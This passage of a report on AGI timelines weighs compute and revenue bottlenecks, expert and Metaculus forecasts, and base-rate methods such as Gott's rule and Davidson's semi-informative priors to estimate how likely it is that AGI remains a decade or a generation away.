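The table assumes that researchers keep improving algorithms at the same rate when their computing power grows more slowly. They may not, because they need computing power to test ideas. Whitfill and colleagues use the economists' equation for research, but count computing power for experiments as the only research effort. In their model, slower growth in compute eventually slows algorithmic progress in the same proportion. If compute grows 1.4-fold a year instead of fivefold, its growth rate falls to about a fifth, measured in logarithms, and a threefold yearly gain from algorithms eventually becomes a 1.26-fold gain. Repeating the progress of the four fast years then takes 19 years again. It would still take 19 if algorithms had been improving 60-fold a year, so whether algorithmic progress depends on compute matters much more than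 how fast it is now.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own projections, in which compute growth slows around 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the simple trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow years.

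The evidence for the model is limited. A test on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families of models checked whether time horizons rise steadily with training compute when the algorithms stay the same. A single slope fitted the 30 data points well, with some levelling off at the top. But the test didn't cover the assumption that algorithmic progress depends on experiments.

Erdil argues indirectly for that assumption. If algorithms had improved threefold a year for the past 30 or 40 years, then finding the brain's algorithms in the 1980s would have taken more computing power than all of evolution used, which he finds implausible. He concludes that the fast improvement started recently, perhaps around 2012, when companies also began to increase their computing power quickly. I find this suggestive but not decisive, because money and talented researchers arrived in the same years.

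The number of researchers also has some effect. When Whitfill and colleagues added staff to the model, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of time horizons by 45% instead of 50%. Using their figures, and assuming that research staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, I estimate that repeating the progress of the four fast years would take about 13 years. AI that does research could have the same effect as hiring many more people. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, concludes that there's a good chance algorithms could keep improving faster and faster without more hardware. An earlier study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that efficiency gains were unlikely to make up fully for slower growth in compute. It also predicted that researchers would turn to more specialised systems,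 which would do less to bring AGI closer.

The model of Whitfill and colleagues also fits recent progress poorly. METR's time horizons have grown much faster since 2024 than before, although training compute has grown at roughly the same rate as before. The most likely explanation is a gain that companies could make only once. Todd notes that reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, used a tiny share of training compute in 2024 and now uses most of it. Companies could therefore increase compute for reinforcement learning much faster than total training compute, but from now on the two have to grow at about the same rate.

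The philosopher Toby Ord expected this change to start slowing progress soon. In February, he wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026) that the compute used for reinforcement learning could grow about tenfold before it matched that used in the first stage of training, and perhaps another tenfold after that. He predicted "a bit of slowdown this year, though not necessarily much". METR's November results show no sign of a slowdown. Ord had said that horizons might keep rising partly because companies were using more computing power on each task. This makes every use of a model more expensive, whereas a company pays to train a model only once.

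### Whether revenue can keep spending growing

Spending could grow quickly for longer if AI earned enough to pay for it. Todd puts the leading companies' revenue at about $100 billion a year and says its growth has sped up, from threefold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of 5.5-fold so far in 2026. If revenue tripled each year, it would reach $10 trillion in about four years, enough to pay for data centres that cost trillions. But Todd thinks AI earning that much would probably be close to AGI. If he's right, revenue high enough to sustain the boom well into the 2030s would mainly suggest that the interval will be short.

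Erdil said in his interview that the $100 billion a year that OpenAI forecast it would earn by 2029 was nowhere near enough to keep the expansion going. The leading AI companies together reached that figure about three years ahead of that date, but it is only a seventh of what the cloud companies are investing this year. There is no shortage of customers, though. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the number that the world's chips could supply was growing three- to fourfold.

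A financial crash could make the slowdown start sooner. Yoshua Bengio told The Guardian, "There is a clear possibility that we will hit a wall" (Landymore, *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*). He said this could cause a crash, because many investors expect AI to keep advancing at the present pace. But he called stalled progress "a minority scenario" and thought continued advances more likely. David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital has written that nothing short of AGI would justify the investments planned for the next decade. The analyst Benedict Evans is less worried, since AI can change advertising, search and software without becoming AGI, and the oil and gas industry spends about $600 billion every year, a figure the cloud companies have since passed.

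If a crash ended the fast growth after one more year instead of four, the world would lose three years of fivefold annual growth, a factor of 125. Making up that growth at 1.4-fold a year would take about 14 years, so AGI could come 11 years later than if the boom had lasted. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, recovery would take less than six years and the delay would be under three. The existing data centres would remain, and researchers might be able to rent them cheaply.

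Spending might also take a long time to recover. Nesov points out that the largest projects of the dot-com boom cost $19 billion to $26 billion in 2025 dollars, and that 25 years later the biggest technology companies could afford only three or four times as much in a year. If AI crashed in the early 2030s, he would expect spending to drop before growing again, and many of today's AI companies to be bankrupt or irrelevant by then.

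## How likely an interval of a generation or more is

A crash in AI spending could delay AGI by more than a decade, or by very little if AGI were already close when the crash came. The chance of a long interval therefore depends on all the disputes covered earlier, and on what counts as long. Here, "many years" means at least ten, counted from November 2022, so AGI would arrive in November 2032 or later. A generation means 25 years, which would end in November 2047, and two generations would end in November 2072.

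### Dates from surveys and forecasting sites

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events). AI Impacts, a research group, surveys researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Metaculus takes forecasts from anyone and combines them into a median.

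| Milestone | What it requires | Forecasts made | Median date | Length of interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | One system that passes several tests a college graduate would find easy | October 2026 | September 2027 | 5 years |
| First general AI (Metaculus) | Harder tests, including robotics | October 2026 | November 2030 | 8 years |
| High-level machine intelligence (AI Impacts) | AI that does every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help | December 2024 | 2042 | 20 years |
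| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters) | AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 | 25 years |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute, experts) | The same | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | 28 years |
| Full automation of labour (AI Impacts) | Machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | December 2024 | 2098 | 76 years |

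Weakly general AI is much easier to achieve than AGI. According to The Decoder, its tests include reading and answering the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam from a picture, and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. A system could pass these tests and still be useless in most jobs. The tests for general AI are closer to what most people mean by AGI, but their robotics requirement makes them stricter in one respect than the definition used here, which covers only mental abilities.

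The two AI Impacts dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so AI that did every task better and more cheaply than people could do every occupation too. Yet the median date for all occupations is 56 years later than that for all tasks. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may explain part of it. The date for tasks implies an interval shorter than a generation, while the date for occupations implies one of three generations.

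Even with a single definition, small changes in method can change the estimates considerably. AI Impacts sometimes names a probability and asks for the year, and sometimes names a year and asks for the probability. Sarma and colleagues note that such differences in framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years. Each researcher gives three pairs of years and probabilities, and an analyst has to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve judgement. Only about 10% of the 19,874 invitations produced a response, and AI Impacts thinks the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less.

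Researchers in a smaller poll from October 2026 gave much earlier dates. The news site Cybernews asked 103 published researchers about AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22% said that such AI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five years. The remaining third or so expected a longer wait, thought AGI impossible or gave no date. The sample is too small to be strong evidence, but the poll's definition is close to the one used here, and the researchers answered after Astra's release.

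### What the panel's medians imply

The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the chance of AGI by 2050:

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

That leaves a 60% chance that AGI arrives after 2050 or never, so by the panel's medians, an interval longer than a generation is more likely than not. The institute also reports a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, again assuming that AGI arrives this century. The same multiplication gives 20% and 60%. On these figures, the chance that the interval lasts at least ten years is above 80%, at least 25 years a little over 60%, and at least 50 years about a third.

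These figures are only approximate, because the product of two medians isn't always the median of the products. Suppose three panelists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 60%, 80% and 95%, and the chance that it would then come by 2050 at 50%, 20% and 90%. The medians are again 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' chances of AGI by 2050 are 30%, 16% and 86%, so the median is 30%. With other answers it could be higher than 40%. The institute could get an exact figure by multiplying each panelist's two answers and then taking the median.

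A median also doesn't show how much the panelists disagree. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty.

The panel defines AGI more strictly than this report does, so its dates are later than the end of the interval as defined here. The system has to outperform nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation, and be on sale for no more than five times the cost of human labour. AI as good as an ordinary capable person would end the interval without meeting the panel's definition, and so would a far better system that a company kept to itself.

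The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when most panelists would agree that AGI exists, which could be some years after AGI arrives. Someone who expects AGI in 2040, followed by a long argument about it, might reasonably answer 2045. The institute has already had to correct its account of an earlier question about what panelists would agree on, according to readers' comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

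The survey closed on 11 May 2026, before Astra, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and METR's assessment of Anthropic. The panel might give earlier dates after those events, but perhaps not much earlier. Experts who answered both times had raised their rating of AI's importance in 2040 by only 0.2 on a ten-level scale over the nine months before the survey.

### Where earlier forecasts went wrong

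Sarma and colleagues point out that no forecasts of AGI have been resolved yet, so the field can't use them to learn whose judgement to trust. The available record comes from forecasts of smaller advances, and experts have underestimated several of those. In a 2022 tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, the experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

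In 2025 the median expert on the institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous open problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. If the chance was the same every year, it was about 6% a year. Claude contributed to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, about a year after the institute published the forecast.

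The panel was also too cautious about time horizons. In spring 2026, the median expert expected the longest 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon in 2030. If the 80% horizon doubled every 3.6 months, the pace METR reported in November, it would grow from 3.1 hours to eight in about five months.

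The median date that AI Impacts' respondents gave for high-level machine intelligence has moved earlier with each survey, from 2061 in 2016 to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. These repeated shifts in one direction suggest that researchers have been slow to absorb the evidence, so the 2042 median, which is also almost two years old, may well be too late.

But Metaculus forecasters have made the opposite mistake. At one point they expected weakly general AI in January 2026, according to The Decoder, and that date passed without it. The forecast for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) moved from December 2026 at the end of 2024 to a median of October 2027 by October 2025, and then to June 2028 by June 2026.

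| Forecast made | Weakly general AI expected | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | December 2026 | 24 months |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | 24 months |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | 24 months |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | 11 months |

For a year and a half, the median forecast for weakly general AI stayed two years away. This can happen even if forecasters make no error. If an event is equally likely in every month, each month that passes without it moves the median one month later. The delay may also be because somebody has to run all the tests on one system and announce the result.

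The forecast date for the first general AI also moved later, though by less. In Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, it went from January 2032 at the end of 2024 to June 2033 in October 2025. A year later it was November 2030, with a one-in-four chance of arrival after October 2036. That puts the chance of an interval of ten years or more at roughly 40%, and the chance of a generation or more well below 25%.

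The underestimates were mostly about single achievements, such as a medal or a proof, while the weakly general AI question requires one system to do several different things. AI seems to gain particular abilities sooner than experts expect, but enthusiasts seem to expect the complete set too early. If so, the experts' record is a good reason to expect faster progress on tests than they forecast, but a weaker reason to expect AGI soon.

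### Estimates from elapsed time alone

One can estimate the interval's length without asking anyone about AI. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott saw the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He reasoned that his visit was equally likely to fall at any point in the Wall's existence, so there was an even chance that at least half of that existence was over and the Wall would stand for no more than another eight years. It stood for another 20, and by his reasoning the chance of it lasting at least that long was about 29%.

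The interval has lasted four years. If today is equally likely to be any point in it, then

P(at least T more years) = 4 / (4 + T)

The interval has a 50% chance of lasting at least four more years and a 14% chance of lasting at least 25 more. Counted from November 2022, it has a 40% chance of lasting ten years or more, a 16% chance of lasting a generation or more, and an 8% chance of lasting two generations.

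Gott's rule uses only the time elapsed so far, not evidence of progress. Its estimate would be the same whether models had learned nothing since ChatGPT or had just cured cancer. The rule also assumes that today is a typical moment in the interval, which may be wrong because people ask when AGI will come most often when it seems close. The estimate also depends heavily on the start date. AI became a research field in 1956 and has gone 70 years without producing AGI. Counting from then, the chance of at least 25 more years is 70/95, or 74%.

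Tom Davidson used the longer clock in a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He called his method "semi-informative priors", because it uses general knowledge about ambitious research goals but deliberately leaves out how capable AI has become. In its simplest form, it treats each year of research as an attempt with the same unknown chance of success. After n years of failure,

P(at least T more years) = (n + k) / (n + k + T)

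Here k reflects how hard the goal seemed at the start, with a 1/(k + 1) chance of success in the first year. Gott's rule is the same formula with n = 4 and k = 0. If the first-year chance in 1956 was one in 300, k is 299. Since n is now 70, the chance of at least 25 more years is 369/394, or 94%. A first-year chance of one in 100 lowers this only to 87%.

Davidson also counted attempts by the amount of research or computing power instead of by calendar time. When these grow quickly, many attempts fit into one year, so AGI is more likely to arrive soon. Combining the different versions, he estimated about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. This implied an 80% to 92% chance that the interval would last past 2047, compared with 16% from Gott's rule.

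Most of that difference comes from the choice of starting year. Starting in 2022 assumes that ChatGPT began something new, which is a judgement about progress. Starting in 1956 gives decades with few researchers and slow computers the same weight as the present, unless one measures attempts by effort, as Davidson did. Base rates are a reason to doubt anyone who is certain that AGI will arrive in 2027, but they support few other conclusions without evidence about AI itself.

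### Weighing the four views

Combining the four views takes that evidence into account. For each view, let w be the chance that it is right and p the chance that, if it is right, AGI is still at least 25 years away. The overall chance that AGI is at least that far away is the sum of w × p across the four views.

Suppose first that only a missing idea could keep AGI away for 25 more years, and that the average wait for such an idea is 20 years. By the waiting-time formula, the chance of waiting at least 25 years is then 29%. Taking two illustrative values, someone who thinks there is a 25% chance that AGI needs a missing idea gets an overall chance of 7%, and someone who thinks there is a 70% chance gets 20%. Counting the generation from November 2022 leaves 21 years, which raises the two results to 9% and 24%.

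The Cybernews poll suggests a weight in between, since 52% of its respondents thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. Using that weight would give 15%. But 66% of respondents thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least 18% must have given both answers. Many researchers who think a breakthrough is needed evidently expect it soon, and for them 29% is too high.

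An interval of at least ten years is far more likely, because it requires only six more years. If AGI depends on a missing idea, the chance of waiting at least six years for it is 74%. Even if AGI were certain to arrive sooner under every other view, a 25% weight on the missing-idea view would give a 19% chance of a ten-year interval, and a 70% weight would give 52%.

The other views could also produce a long interval, so the next table estimates the probability that each would. Every number in it is illustrative except the 29%, which depends on a guess about the average wait. The 40% for gradual progress is a compromise between Ege Erdil's median of about 2045 for automating remote work and much later dates such as Robin Hanson's 2150. The 20% for deliberate restraint is low because a ban would be hard to enforce for a generation.

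| View | Chance of 25 more years if it is right | Weight: expects fast research | Weight: undecided | Weight: expects gradual progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted research ends the interval soon | 0% | 70% | 25% | 10% |
| An idea is missing | 29% | 15% | 25% | 35% |
| General ability arrives piece by piece | 40% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| People hold the interval open | 20% | 5% | 25% | 5% |
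| **Overall chance of 25 more years** | | **9%** | **22%** | **31%** |

The three people agree about how long AGI would take under each view, but their answers still range from 9% to 31%. Changing the average wait for a missing idea has less effect. If the undecided person doubles it from 20 years to 40, the overall chance rises from 22% to 28%. If AI makes the search 1.7 times as fast, the chance falls to 18%. Most of the disagreement in this example is therefore about which view is right. In published work, too, people argue much more about whether AI research is accelerating, or whether language models lack something essential, than about how many decades a missing idea would take to find.

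No weighting of the four chances in this table can produce the Forecasting Research Institute's 60%, because none of them is above 40%. Its panelists must expect longer delays under at least some of the views, or be forecasting something harder than AGI as defined here. Their definition suggests that a harder target explains part of the gap.

All four views could also be wrong. In *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, defining AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He attributes delays up to 2045 to obstacles such as missing memory or a shortage of computing power. He allows for dates after 2045 mainly because he may be "fundamentally wrong about everything". The person who expects fast research could give a 10% weight to all four views being wrong and shrink the other weights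 in proportion. If that case carried a 50% chance of 25 more years without AGI, the person's overall chance would rise from 9% to about 13%.
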